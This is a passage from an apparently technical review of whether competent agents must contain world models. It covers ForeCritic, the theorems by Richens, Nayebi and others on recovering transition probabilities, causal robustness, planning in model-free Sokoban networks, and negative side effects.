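Trying to predict everything can also lead a limited model to the wrong choice. In one of their examples, each program's output has one success bit and ten irrelevant bits. The first program succeeds with probability 0.8, and each of its other bits is 1 with probability 0.1. For the second program, the figures are 0.3 and 0.9. A model that must use one probability for all 11 bits predicts the outputs best with 0.16 for the first program and 0.85 for the second, so it always chooses the worse program. The same model chooses correctly when it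 is fitted to the success bit alone. As in Grimm and colleagues' comparison with maximum likelihood, the problem is that the model is too simple to predict everything accurately.

Predicting too little can also lead to worse choices. Suppose one program always scores 0.6, and another scores 0.61 with probability 0.51 and 0 otherwise. The second wins slightly more often, so a selector that predicts winners would choose it. A selector that predicts scores would choose the first, because the second averages only 0.31.

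Lee and colleagues trained their selector, ForeCritic, on 5,000 pairs of programs that had already run. On 12,438 other pairs, it chose the better program 79.4% of the time, up from 54.5% before training. On pairs where it had seen neither program in training, it reached 71.5%. General-purpose language models scored 53% to 62%, but they had no training on these results, so the comparison mostly shows the value of learning from real runs. Testing whether it helps to skip predicting the logs would require comparing ForeCritic with a model trained on the same runs to predict them.

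They then used ForeCritic in three existing agents on ten tasks. In AIDE and ML-Master it replaced the test runs during the search, and in ForeAgent it replaced a language model that compared programs. The last column gives the scores with Jev, a similar selector that was right on only 56% of pairs.

| Agent | Mean time per task, original | With ForeCritic | Mean score, original | With ForeCritic | With Jev |
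|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 3,164 s | 725 s | 0.600 | 0.599 | 0.499 |
| ML-Master | 3,711 s | 497 s | 0.616 | 0.609 | 0.484 |
| ForeAgent | 4,111 s | 884 s | 0.527 | 0.607 | 0.472 |

The time savings are large. The scores are harder to interpret because each agent ran only once per task and the average includes three tasks on which a lower score is better.

This is also an unusually favourable setting for predicting less. Choosing which program to run is nearly a one-step decision, and in a one-step decision a model only needs to get the expected rewards right. In a task with many steps, such as a robot crossing a room, the model also has to predict where each step will leave the robot.

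### Which conditions favour which approach

Predicting only task quantities works best when the task is fixed, the agent trains on it, and rewards are plentiful. ForeCritic's main test met all three conditions. Every pair of programs had a known winner, and all 26 machine-learning tasks in the test had also appeared in training. Under these conditions, agents with small capacity gain the most from a narrow model.

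When rewards are rare or experience is hard to collect, an agent usually benefits from predicting something more. What it should predict depends on how much of the scene is irrelevant. Ni and colleagues found that predicting whole observations worked best in clean grid worlds, but self-prediction, in which the agent predicts its own latent states, worked better with noise. Self-prediction is therefore the safer choice for cluttered scenes, and it also beat reconstruction on Procgen. Adding bisimulation losses to self-prediction has so far helped little.

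The two approaches should become more alike as the number of training tasks grows, because a model that must give correct values for many reward functions has to predict much of the environment. An agent can still choose its actions using a different small part of that model for each task, as the masked agents do.

If nobody knows the task during training, there are no task rewards to predict. Zhu notes that ordinary images and videos can teach an agent about the world, and most come without rewards. A broad model also suits an agent that learns only from recordings, since it can't go back to collect what its model missed. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, describes Dreamer 4, an agent trained entirely inside a detailed model of *Minecraft*. It found diamonds after learning only from recorded play. But even a broad model is of limited use on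 a new task until the agent knows what that task rewards.

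## What does competence at many goals force an agent to know?

A narrow model can be enough for an agent with one fixed task, but it may not be enough for an agent that learns its goal only when someone gives it one. The theorem by Richens and colleagues about recovering transition probabilities from such an agent's choices applies however the agent was designed or trained.

### Goals, depth and failure

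The agent in this theorem is a goal-conditioned policy, a rule that takes the history so far and a goal, and returns an action. There are no rewards. A basic goal specifies which states or actions must occur, and when: now, at the next step, or eventually. A longer goal is an ordered sequence of basic goals, and its depth is the number of basic goals it contains. For example, "Eventually reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher at the next step" has depth 2. A goal can also include alternatives, as when a maintenance robot must either fix a machine or find an engineer.

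The theorem requires the agent's normalised regret, here called its failure rate, to be at most δ for every goal up to depth n. For example, if the best possible chance of success is 0.4 and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed with probability at least 0.36.

The environment must have finitely many states, the agent must be able to observe the current state fully, and the transition probabilities must stay the same over time. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other. The robot's world fails this last condition because a broken vase stays broken. So suppose the robot can now go back to the door and replace a broken vase, and the direct route breaks the vase only some of the time, with probability p.

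### A bet on how often the vase breaks

To find p, an observer gives the robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. The first is to start with the action "direct" and then break the vase at most k times in ten trips along the direct route. The second is to start with "detour" and then break the vase more than k times in ten trips. The starting action only shows which way the robot has chosen and doesn't count as a trip.

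Each trip breaks the vase with probability p, whatever the robot wants, and the robot can always return for another trip. All it can do to improve its chances is to pick the likelier alternative at the start. If p is 0.3, these are the chances:

| k | At most k breakages | More than k breakages | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | More than k |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | More than k |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | At most k |
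| 4 | 85% | 15% | At most k |

The observer raises k one step at a time and notes where the robot's choice changes. A perfect robot switches at k = 3, and dividing 3 by the ten trips gives 0.3, the true probability. In general, a perfect agent switches at the median number of breakages, which never differs from the average by more than one.

An imperfect agent may switch early or late. With δ = 0.4, the robot may choose the worse alternative whenever its chance is at least 60% of the better one's. This holds at k = 2, where the ratio is 62%, but not at k = 1 or k = 3. The switch therefore comes at k = 2 or k = 3, and the estimate is 0.2 or 0.3.

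For a true probability P and an estimate P̂, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each trip uses two basic goals, one for taking the route and one for the outcome, and the opening move uses one more. A depth of 51 therefore allows 25 trips. With P = 0.5, n = 51 and no failures, the error is at most √(0.5/50) = 0.1.

The bound comes from a standard inequality about how far a random count can be from its average. With no failures, the inequality places the switch within one standard deviation of the average count. For 25 trips with P = 0.5, the standard deviation is 2.5 breakages, so the bound is 2.5/25 = 0.1. This is loose for a perfect agent, which would switch at 12 or 13, an error of only 0.02.

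Greater depth can make up for frequent failure. With δ = 0.99, the bound at depth 51 is 1, which is uninformative. At depth 5,001 it is 0.1 again. An agent that reaches only a hundredth of the best possible success rate at every goal of this depth must still carry accurate information about the environment.

The observer can miss rare events. If the direct route breaks the vase 2% of the time, the chance of no breakages in 25 trips is 60%. A perfect robot then bets on "at most 0", so the observer estimates the chance of breakage as zero. The robot would bet differently only with 35 trips or more, which requires a depth of at least 71.

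### Recovering a model in practice

Richens and colleagues tested the idea on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. The recovery procedure used only the agents' choices in a simpler kind of bet, between a run of successes and a run of failures. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

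| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals hardly helped with agents that had only 500 steps of experience, presumably because those agents had little accurate knowledge to reveal. The best figure, 0.031, is about what the agents' own sampling error would produce. With 100 state-action pairs, 10,000 steps give each pair about 100 samples, and an estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 samples is off by about 0.03 on average. The procedure therefore seems to have recovered nearly everything the agents knew.

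Every agent failed completely at some of the goals. The theorem gives no guarantee for such agents, but the procedure still worked, and the error fell with depth at about the rate the theorem gives. However, the agents chose their actions by planning with explicit models, so the experiment shows that an agent's choices can reveal a model it already has, but doesn't test whether an agent built without a model would acquire one.

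### Agents that act at random or can't see

The extension to random policies in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* has a limitation. Suppose the robot tosses a coin to choose its opening move. The two alternatives' chances of success add up to 1, so the robot succeeds exactly half the time, whatever p is. That is at least half of the best possible chance, so its failure rate on these goals never exceeds 0.5, even though its choices carry no information about p.

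Cifuentes therefore requires δ to be below 0.5. The observer looks for the largest k at which the agent is at least as likely to choose "more than k" as "at most k". For 25 trips and a true probability of 0.5, the error is at most 0.18 with no failures and 0.28 with δ = 0.4. For an agent that doesn't randomise, the limits are 0.1 and 0.13.

The result holds even for agents that see the state only partly, or not at all, because the goals have no deadline. A blind robot that moves at random will eventually stand at the door with a whole vase and take the direct route, and it will do so as many times as the goal requires. Random movement is therefore as good a way as any to complete the trips. The robot needs skill only for its opening move, when it must know whether p makes "at most k" the likelier outcome.

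As Cifuentes points out, such an agent can achieve a goal without ever knowing that it has. The result depends on stating goals in terms of the true states. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, and every state looks the same, the best policy doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so no one can recover them from it. The result might also fail if the agent is penalized for taking too long.

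Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. A choice between "at most k" and "more than k" breakages in 25 trips covers more than 33 million possible sequences of outcomes. The simpler goals involve just two sequences, such as one breakage or four safe trips in a row. With p = 0.3, a perfect robot prefers three safe trips in a row (a chance of 0.343) to one breakage (0.3), but prefers one breakage to four safe trips in a row (0.240). Those two choices show that p is between 0.276 and 0.318. With runs of up to about n trips, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than the 1/√n of the original bound. This version again assumes that the agent doesn't randomise.

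Some of these simple goals are almost impossible to achieve. At p = 0.5, the chance of a run of 25 breakages is less than one in 33 million. The failure rate is relative to the best possible agent's performance, so the theorem treats this goal like any other. In practice, though, nobody could tell from the results whether an agent was good at it.

### Good on average

To work from average regret, rather than a limit at every goal, and to allow random policies, Nayebi starts from a formula for a single bet. If the two alternatives have chances of ½ + m and ½ − m, and the agent picks the worse one with probability w, its regret is

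δ = w · 4m / (1 + 2m)

Suppose the two alternatives have a 75% and a 25% chance of success, and the agent picks the worse one a tenth of the time. It succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70 instead of 0.75, a regret of 0.05/0.75 ≈ 0.067. Low regret therefore forces the agent to usually choose correctly when a bet is clear, but barely constrains its choices when a bet is close. Close bets occur only for values of k near the average count, so we can still use the agent's choices at other values to estimate where the switch should come.

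The resulting limit on the average error has two main parts. One is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of attempts, and the other is proportional to the average regret. With 10,000 attempts and an average regret of 1%, the limit is about 0.03.

Whether 1% is a low average regret depends on the size of the environment. Nayebi averages over every combination of state, action and next state, and in a large environment most of these transitions are impossible. Consider an agent that always bets on "at most k" and then moves at random. It is right about every impossible transition, and it is wrong about a transition with probability p only when k is below the average count, which is about a fraction p of the time. The probabilities of all the possible next states add up to 1, so with many attempts the agent's average regret is about one divided by the number of states. That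 is 5% with 20 states and 0.1% with 1,000, so in the larger environment an agent that knows nothing about the transitions meets a 1% limit.

The theorem still holds in such a case, because a model that sets every probability to zero also has an average error of only one divided by the number of states. An average-case result shows that an agent has a useful model only if the regret is well below that figure or the evaluation concentrates on transitions that occur.

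### What memory must keep apart

When an agent doesn't see the full state, Nayebi uses even-odds bets about observations. The agent predicts whether some event will follow a given series of actions, and scores if it is right.

Suppose the robot faces a closed door that looks the same locked or unlocked. In one history, the robot saw someone unlock it a minute ago, and a push will open it with probability 0.9. In another, it saw someone lock it, and the probability is 0.1. If the robot's memory is identical in both cases, it must bet the same way on whether a push will open the door, or randomise with the same odds. Its chances of being wrong in the two cases add up to 1, so it succeeds half the time on average. The best possible rate is 0.9, so its average regret is 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 0.44. If pairs of histories like this make up a tenth of the evaluation, merging them all adds at least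 0.044 to the overall average regret, so an agent with lower average regret must distinguish at least some of them.

This theorem applies only to histories that call for opposite, confident bets. A memory may merge two histories in which the door opens with probability 0.9 and 0.6, respectively, because "it will open" is the better bet in both.

The same argument applies to lasting conditions, which Nayebi calls regimes. If the building locks its doors at night and the corridor has no windows, the robot should make opposite bets by day and by night even though it sees the same view. To keep its regret low, it must remember whether it is day or night, or something that stands in for this. Nayebi compares the function of such variables to that of emotions, since they persist and influence behaviour across many tasks, but makes no claim about experience. A further result is that if two agents'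 regret on the same bets tends to zero and neither keeps needless distinctions, their memories must divide the tested histories into the same groups, though they may label the groups differently.

Even-odds bets show only which outcome is more likely. Nayebi demonstrates this with two environments. In each, a hidden coin toss at the start decides whether the agent will see only 0s or only 1s from then on. Suppose the chance of 0s is 0.6 in the first and 0.9 in the second. The best reply to every even-odds bet is the same in both, so even a perfect agent's replies can't show which environment it is in.

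The remedy is to let the agent choose between the event and a lottery with a known chance of winning, and to repeat this for many lotteries. With ten lotteries whose chances are 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, a perfect agent prefers betting on 0s to six of them in the first environment and to nine in the second. The fractions 6/10 and 9/10 are the two probabilities. With K lotteries and an average regret of δ̄, the mean squared error of such estimates is at most

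2δ̄ + 1/(4K²)

For ten lotteries and no regret, this is 0.0025, or a typical error of 0.05. With an average regret of 1%, the typical error can rise to 0.15. Repeating the procedure for enough different events recovers the agent's predictive state. Varying the lottery has the same effect as varying the price of the rain ticket earlier, or raising k in the goals about the vase.

### When the environment changes

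Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, keep the agent's objective fixed and change the environment. They describe the environment with a causal model, which consists of a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and the probabilities of each variable's values given its direct causes. Such a model can be used to predict the effects of interventions, which correlations alone can't. The changes include fixing a variable at some value, shifting or reversing its values, and choosing between such changes at random. The agent knows which change has occurred but can't practise in the new conditions.

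They prove that in almost all tasks of this kind, the optimal decisions under all these changes determine a causal model of the environment. As with the vase, the proof uses the point at which the optimal decision switches. Suppose a program scores a point for correctly predicting whether a garden path will be wet. A gardener turns on the sprinkler on a fraction q of days, chosen at random, and covers the path on the rest, which keeps it dry. The program is given q but not what the gardener did today. If the sprinkler wets the path with probability 0.8, the path is wet with probability 0.8q. A perfect program switches from predicting "dry" to predicting "wet" when 0.8q passes 0.5, at q = 0.625. An observer who sees where the switch happens can then compute the probability that the sprinkler wets the path, 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

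A forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, explains the intuition for the rest of the model. To do well despite changes, the agent must know how the direct causes of its utility (its score) affect that utility, how their own causes affect them, and so on upstream.

The guarantee covers only variables that lie upstream of the utility. For the program, these include the sprinkler, the rain and whatever brings the rain, even causes that the program never observes. A barometer counts too if the program consults it, even though it doesn't wet the path, because its reading affects the decision and so the score. But if the sprinkler also floods a neighbour's cellar, the theorem doesn't require the program to know about the flood, because the flood doesn't affect the score. In Richens and Everitt's six-variable example, the guarantee leaves out one variable for this reason.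 It also leaves out the vase when the robot's reward depends only on where the robot is.

Even a variable upstream of the payoff may never alter the best decision if it changes only how much the payoff varies, not its average. Such cases require an exact coincidence in the numbers, which is why the theorem is stated for "almost all" cases. If an agent has a small regret, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to that regret, and the recovered diagram may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt demonstrated the recovery on 1,000 simulated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables.

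Their proof assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. This assumption holds for forecasting and classification, but not for a robot that moves things. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove a version of the result for agents whose actions change their environment.

Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged one. Suppose a room's temperature and its thermometer reading change together within a single time step. The transition probabilities are equally consistent with the temperature affecting the reading and the reading affecting the temperature. An agent can pursue any goal in the unchanged environment without knowing which is true, but if someone holds a match to the thermometer, the agent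 needs to know.

The comparison holds for variables that affect the utility. For other variables, the theorem about goals covers more because its task family includes goals about every state. A robot competent at all of those goals must know how often the vase breaks, but a robot judged only on reaching the desk can adapt perfectly without knowing this.

Neither theorem settles what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion. Nayebi gives an example with a hidden coin toss. In one world, the toss decides the next state, whatever the agent does. In another, action A shows the coin as it landed and action B shows the opposite side. Either action gives heads half the time in both worlds, so the transition probabilities are identical. But if the agent took action A and saw heads, action B would have shown heads in the first world and tails in the second.

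### How much depends on the choice of goals

The task family contains a separate set of bets for each transition probability that an observer recovers. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 25 attempts, each combination has 26 possible values of k, which makes 52,000 goals. If no goal in the family depends on the vase, the guarantee does not cover the vase. Nayebi states that no theorem can force an agent to distinguish states that its goals never test. In the clearest case, the blind robot must know p only because its opening move is a bet on p.

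This doesn't make the theorems circular. The goals don't specify p, so an agent that bets well on them must have got information about p elsewhere, whatever its design. The theorems also give the accuracy this information must have for a given level of performance. But the title "General agents contain world models" suggests that the result follows from generality, while the proof relies on a particular set of bets.

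Richens and colleagues reply that although their theorem is stated for all goals up to depth n, the proof uses only about n of them for each transition, and these are simple navigation tasks with two alternatives. Other sets of simple tasks would probably also work, and their own experiment used a different one. They suggest that an agent could therefore learn enough from simple training tasks to handle, in principle, tasks it has never practised. Cifuentes's result on goals with only two sequences strengthens this reply.

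The reply shows that the goals needn't be difficult or varied in kind, but not that they can leave out part of the environment, since the proof still needs bets on every transition the observer wants to recover. A stronger reply would be that ordinary tasks already contain such bets. For example, when a delivery robot chooses between a short route that is sometimes blocked and a long one that is always open, its choice reveals something about how often it expects the short route to be blocked. Enough such choices might determine many of the probabilities. Richens and colleagues leave it to future work to identify "universal" sets of tasks that would guarantee this.

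Permanent changes are also a problem, even for a family with a goal about every state, because the proof assumes the robot can return and try again. If nobody can replace the vase, the robot's attempts end the first time it breaks, and the bet on 25 trips no longer works.

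## Can a competent agent do without a world model?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991) that intelligent machines don't need internal models, because the world is its own best model. A robot that needs to know where a wall is can look, and what it sees will be more up to date than its memory. On this view, intelligent behaviour comes from quick loops between sensing and acting. Richens and colleagues concede that model-free agents have since largely supported Brooks's view by handling a wide range of tasks.

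However, a camera shows a robot only the present. It can show that the vase is whole, but not how often taking the direct route breaks it. An agent can manage without predictions if it can correct each mistake as it happens, which works for steering round furniture but not for avoiding permanent damage. Harwood and colleagues also note that Brooks was arguing against representations that engineers designed by hand. His argument leaves open whether an agent without such a representation learns an implicit model during training.

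### Goals that end at the next step

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent needs no accurate world model if each of its goals is to enter some set of states on the next step. The best action for such a goal is the one most likely to lead into that set. Even if the agent always picks that action, its choices put no limit on any single transition probability.

The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every action is then equally good for every goal, so whatever the agent does is optimal. This holds whether the chance of breaking the vase is 0, 1 or anything in between. An observer who sees only the agent's choices can't rule out such an environment, and so can't rule out any value for that chance.

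The observer can still learn from the robot's choices how the routes compare. If the robot's goal is to break the vase and it takes the direct route, the observer learns that this route is at least as likely to break the vase as the detour. The direct route therefore can't have a 20% chance of breaking the vase while the detour has an 80% chance, though either figure alone remains possible.

Richens and colleagues conclude that world models become necessary only when goals take several steps, but even a single choice can reveal a probability if the agent compares an uncertain event with a known chance, as in Nayebi's lotteries. Suppose the robot had a third action that the observer knew broke the vase exactly 30% of the time. The robot's choice between that action and the direct route would then show whether the direct route's chance of breaking the vase is above or below 30%. The longer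 goals provide a similar comparison by making the agent bet on a count.

### What 46 bits contain

Harwood and colleagues show that in an environment with n states and m actions, a policy optimal for one reward function carries n log m bits of information about the environment. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is 20 × log₂ 5 ≈ 46 bits. A full description of this environment takes 1,900 numbers, because each of its 100 state-action pairs has 19 free next-state probabilities. Recording just one yes-or-no fact about each number would take 1,900 bits.

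The 46 bits come from counting policies. There are 5²⁰ deterministic policies, or about 95 trillion. Harwood and colleagues prove that almost every environment has exactly one optimal policy, and that each policy is optimal in an equal share of environments. The shares are equal because any environment where policy A is optimal can be turned into one where policy B is optimal by swapping the effects of A's action and B's action in each state. B then does what A did before. Swapping again restores the original, so the environments where A is optimal match those where B is optimal one to one. Learning the optimal policy therefore narrows the possible environments to one 95-trillionth of the original set, a gain of 46 bits.

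This assumes a symmetric prior, meaning that relabelling the actions doesn't change the observer's initial probabilities for the different environments. With E for the environment and Π for its optimal policy, the information is

I(E; Π) = H(Π) − H(Π | E) = H(Π)

The second term is zero because the environment determines the optimal policy. The 46 bits are therefore the policy's entropy, which is the number of bits needed to record one of five actions for each of 20 states. If the observer already expected a particular action to be best in each state with probability 0.9, and the other four were equally likely, the policy's entropy would be only about 13 bits, assuming the states are independent.

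The figure also doesn't depend on how far ahead the agent looks. An agent that maximises reward over only the next step carries 46 bits, provided it may start in any state. So does one that maximises it over thousands of steps. A measure of how much an agent has to foresee should distinguish between these two agents.

These results fit with the theorem about immediate goals. Suppose each of two actions has an unknown chance of leading to a prize, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Learning which action is better gives one bit of information. It raises the better action's expected chance of leading to the prize from 1/2 to 2/3, but the true chance could still be almost anything.

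Harwood and colleagues describe their figure of 46 bits as a lower bound on the "implicit world model" that optimal behaviour requires. "Model" seems too strong a word, because the 46 bits are mostly information about which actions are better than others, and an agent can have that information without being able to predict what follows each action.

### A policy as the limiting case

A policy is nevertheless decision-sufficient for its own task, since it gives the optimal action for each state. It is the limiting case of a decision-sufficient model, one that covers a single task and makes no predictions.

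An agent with more tasks could store a separate set of answers for each. To answer the 52,000 bets about transitions in the previous section, it would need a table of 52,000 opening moves, at one bit each. But for each transition, a perfect agent's answer switches only once as k rises, so the agent could instead store the 2,000 switching points in under 10,000 bits. Those points are estimates of the transition probabilities, so compressing the table turns it into a world model.

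### Learning values and learning a model

Model-free and model-based learning sometimes give the same answer. Parr, Li and colleagues (2008) proved this for linear methods, which estimate a state's value as a weighted sum of the state's features, in *An Analysis of Linear Models, Linear Value-Function Approximation, and Feature Selection for Reinforcement Learning*. A model-free method, temporal-difference learning, repeatedly moves each state's estimate towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. A model-based method fits the best linear predictions of the reward and the next features, then computes values from those predictions. Given the same data, both methods arrive at the same weights.

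Suppose there is one feature, x, and the data contain two steps. The first starts at x = 1, earns nothing and leads to x = 2. The second starts at x = 2, earns 2 and ends the task, where x = 0. The best linear fit predicts a reward of 0.8x and a next feature of 0.4x. With γ = 0.9, the weight w that gives each state its value in this model satisfies

w = 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4w, so w = 1.25

Temporal-difference learning settles where its errors, multiplied by the feature, add up to zero:

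1 × (0 + 0.9 × 2w − w) + 2 × (2 − 2w) = 0, so w = 1.25

The model wrongly predicts that x will fall from 1 to 0.4, when it rises to 2. The model-free learner doesn't predict x, but it learns the same wrong values, 1.25 and 2.5 instead of 1.8 and 2. Learning without a model therefore doesn't prevent the errors that come from having too few features.

The two learners hold different information, however. Many models would give a weight of 1.25, including one that predicts a reward of 1.25x and then the end of the task, so no one can recover the fitted model from the weight. The result also concerns only the value of a single policy, and the fitted model doesn't predict the effects of other actions.

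Many model-free agents use experience replay, which means they store past experience and train on it repeatedly. Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to Use Parametric Models in Reinforcement Learning?*, argue that this memory works much like a model. Given a stored state and action, it supplies a reward and a next state, so the agent can improve its value estimates through more computation, without new data. If the robot broke the vase on three of ten direct trips, replaying those trips produces a breakage 30% of the time, as would a model estimated from them.

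Van Hasselt and colleagues predicted that replay would match or beat a learned model used only to generate imagined steps from states the agent had already visited. On Atari games, their replay-based agent made better use of limited data than earlier agents with learned models. Unlike replay, a learned model can estimate the outcome of an action the agent never tried in a given state. An agent doesn't need its replay memory once training ends, so it may keep only a policy or a value function.

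### Planning inside model-free networks

A network trained without a model may still learn to predict and plan. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a network called DRC to play Sokoban, where a wrong push can make a level impossible to finish. DRC had no built-in rules, model or search procedure. Its memory has the same layout as the board, and the network updates this memory several times before each move.

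After a billion steps of training, DRC solved 99% of new levels, compared with 84% for an agent designed to simulate future moves. DRC had trained on levels with four boxes, but its performance dropped only 3.5% on levels with seven. Making it wait for up to ten steps before its first move raised its success on harder levels by about 5%, while the same delay didn't help a simpler memory network.

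Guez and colleagues deliberately define planning by behaviour of this kind, not by what happens inside the network. But an agent that doesn't plan might also benefit from extra time if it follows a complicated rule of thumb that takes several passes to compute. Bush, Chung and colleagues therefore looked inside a DRC network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the evaluations influence its actions.

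They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's activations. One probe used the 32 numbers that one layer of the network holds for a square to predict whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Another did the same for the agent's steps onto the square. Both did far better than probes that read the board directly. Together, their predictions formed routes from boxes to targets, which grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The decoded routes became more accurate when the agent had to wait for five steps.

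A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues changed the network's activations to see whether the agent's behaviour changed too. In 200 levels, the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route. Altering the third layer made it take the long route and solve the level 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random changes of similar size. In another 200 levels, they tried to make it push a box the long way round, and succeeded 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random changes. This is good evidence that the routes the probe detects guide the agent's choices.

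*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes part of the mechanism, found in another DRC network's weights. Some of the network's channels, which are grids of activations covering the board, each represent a direction of movement. A high activation on a square means a box there will move in that direction. The connecting weights extend a route by shifting activation one square at a time, matching the effect of a push in the game. Walls produce negative activations, which can spread back along a blocked route and erase it.

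Clearing the information that 59 of these channels had carried over from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for 37 other channels. When Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened the route-extending weights by a factor of 1.4, a network trained on 10 × 10 boards solved a 40 × 40 level. They claim to have found only parts of a transition model. The same channels also behave somewhat like action values, so this network doesn't separate prediction from evaluation as clearly as MuZero does.

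This network can also gain thinking time without being forced to wait. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes how the network "paces" around the level until its plan settles, which helps it avoid greedy moves.

These agents are model-free in their design and training, but at least one of them learned part of a model anyway. Sokoban encourages this because every level has a new layout, which makes memorised answers of little use, while the effect of a push is always the same. DRC's board-shaped memory also makes that effect easy to represent. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in another type of network, but left open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

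### Having a model and using one

Under the theorems about many goals, an observer can recover accurate transition probabilities from an agent's choices. Richens and colleagues conclude that such an agent has learned a world model, so there is "no model-free path" to general agents. Their recovery procedure is the same for every agent and is not trained on the true probabilities. A probe, by contrast, is trained on correct answers, so it can be unclear whether the agent or the probe has learned the model.

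Bush and colleagues' interventions largely answer that worry about probes. Richens and colleagues object that using interventions as proof of a world model may be circular, because expecting an agent to adapt sensibly to an altered representation already assumes it has a causal model. The objection applies when researchers assume the agent will adapt, but Bush and colleagues measured whether it did, and the intervention failed in about a fifth of the box levels.

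Recovering a world model from an agent's behaviour also requires the observer to know that the agent is good at its goals, as with the robot's one-line rule. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. But on their account the observer imposes the model from outside, and that model may be trivial.

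Richens and colleagues make a similar criticism of older theorems that assign beliefs and preferences to an agent whose choices are consistent. One may be able to assign a world model even to an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing. Their theorem avoids this problem because it recovers the environment's true probabilities, not beliefs chosen to fit the behaviour. They accept that it doesn't show what the agent uses the information for, or what the agent "knows" in any deeper sense.

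An observer could recover every transition probability from the table of 52,000 answers, even though the agent only looks them up and has no component that predicts anything. Whoever filled in the table needed that information.

As with the blocked route, changing the environment could help distinguish an agent that looks up its answers in a table from one that uses a model. Suppose we replace the vase with a more fragile one and retrain the agent on a single bet about it. If the agent works out its answers from one stored probability, its answers to related bets should change too, but if it uses a table, only the retrained answer will change. Having a model matters in large part because an agent that stores its knowledge in one place can use what it learns in one task to improve at others.

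In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent's competence, and so what its behaviour reveals, varies from one part of the environment to another. They prove that an agent whose policy is suboptimal and depends only on the current state and the goal will fall below any fixed standard on some sufficiently long goal. Because small shortfalls multiply, an agent that does 99% as well as possible at one sub-goal will do only about 37% as well as possible at a goal that repeats it 100 times, if the attempts are independent.

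They therefore test each transition separately, using goals that depend on that transition alone. If the agent's failure rate on these goals is at most δ, which must be below one half, the estimate for a transition with true probability P is within

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

of the truth, where n is the maximum depth of the goals. With n = 25, δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, this is about 0.055. For transitions that don't pass, they prove that any model built from the agent's behaviour must differ from the real environment.

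The procedure takes the true probability as an input and checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with it. It can therefore show which parts of a known environment an agent handles accurately, but it can't determine the probabilities in an unknown environment.

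## What happens to things the model leaves out?

When breaking the vase carries no penalty, the robot's three-location model gives the correct value for every policy that doesn't depend on the vase, but it doesn't predict that the direct route breaks the vase. If breaking it carries a penalty p, the direct route is worth 1 − p, while the detour is still worth 0.9. The model still values the direct route at 1, which is wrong for any p above zero, but the robot's choice is wrong only when p exceeds 0.1. At p = 0.05, the direct route is still better (0.95 against 0.9). At p = 0.3, the robot takes the direct route and gets 0.7, when the detour would have given it 0.9.

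If the robot's reward includes this penalty, training can lower the model's estimate for the direct route without adding the vase to the state. This works if the vase is whole at the start of every run. But suppose it is already broken in half the runs and p is 0.16. The average penalty is then 0.08, so the model's estimate for the direct route is 0.92 and the robot always takes it. When the vase is whole, the direct route is worth only 0.84 and the detour is better. To choose correctly, the robot has to take into account whether the vase is already broken.

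In the original task, the reward doesn't include the vase, even if the robot's owner is fond of it. Breaking the vase is then a negative side effect, which *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) defines as an undesired effect that occurs in addition to the intended ones.

### Where side effects fall

*Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) sorts the contents of an environment by whether the agent can influence them and whether they affect its reward. In the paper's example, someone opens a curtain to let in sunlight and scares away a bird, while a plane crosses the sky.

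| | Affects the reward | Doesn't affect the reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can influence it | Curtain | Bird |
| The agent can't influence it | Weather | Plane |

The vase is in the same category as the bird, and so is any other side effect that the reward omits. Wang and colleagues treat everything except the curtain as noise, because opening the curtain is the best action whatever the weather, the bird and the plane do. They allow a model to leave out something uncontrollable only if it doesn't influence the controllable part and its effect on the reward is additive. A sailor can't ignore the wind, for example, because it changes how the boat moves.

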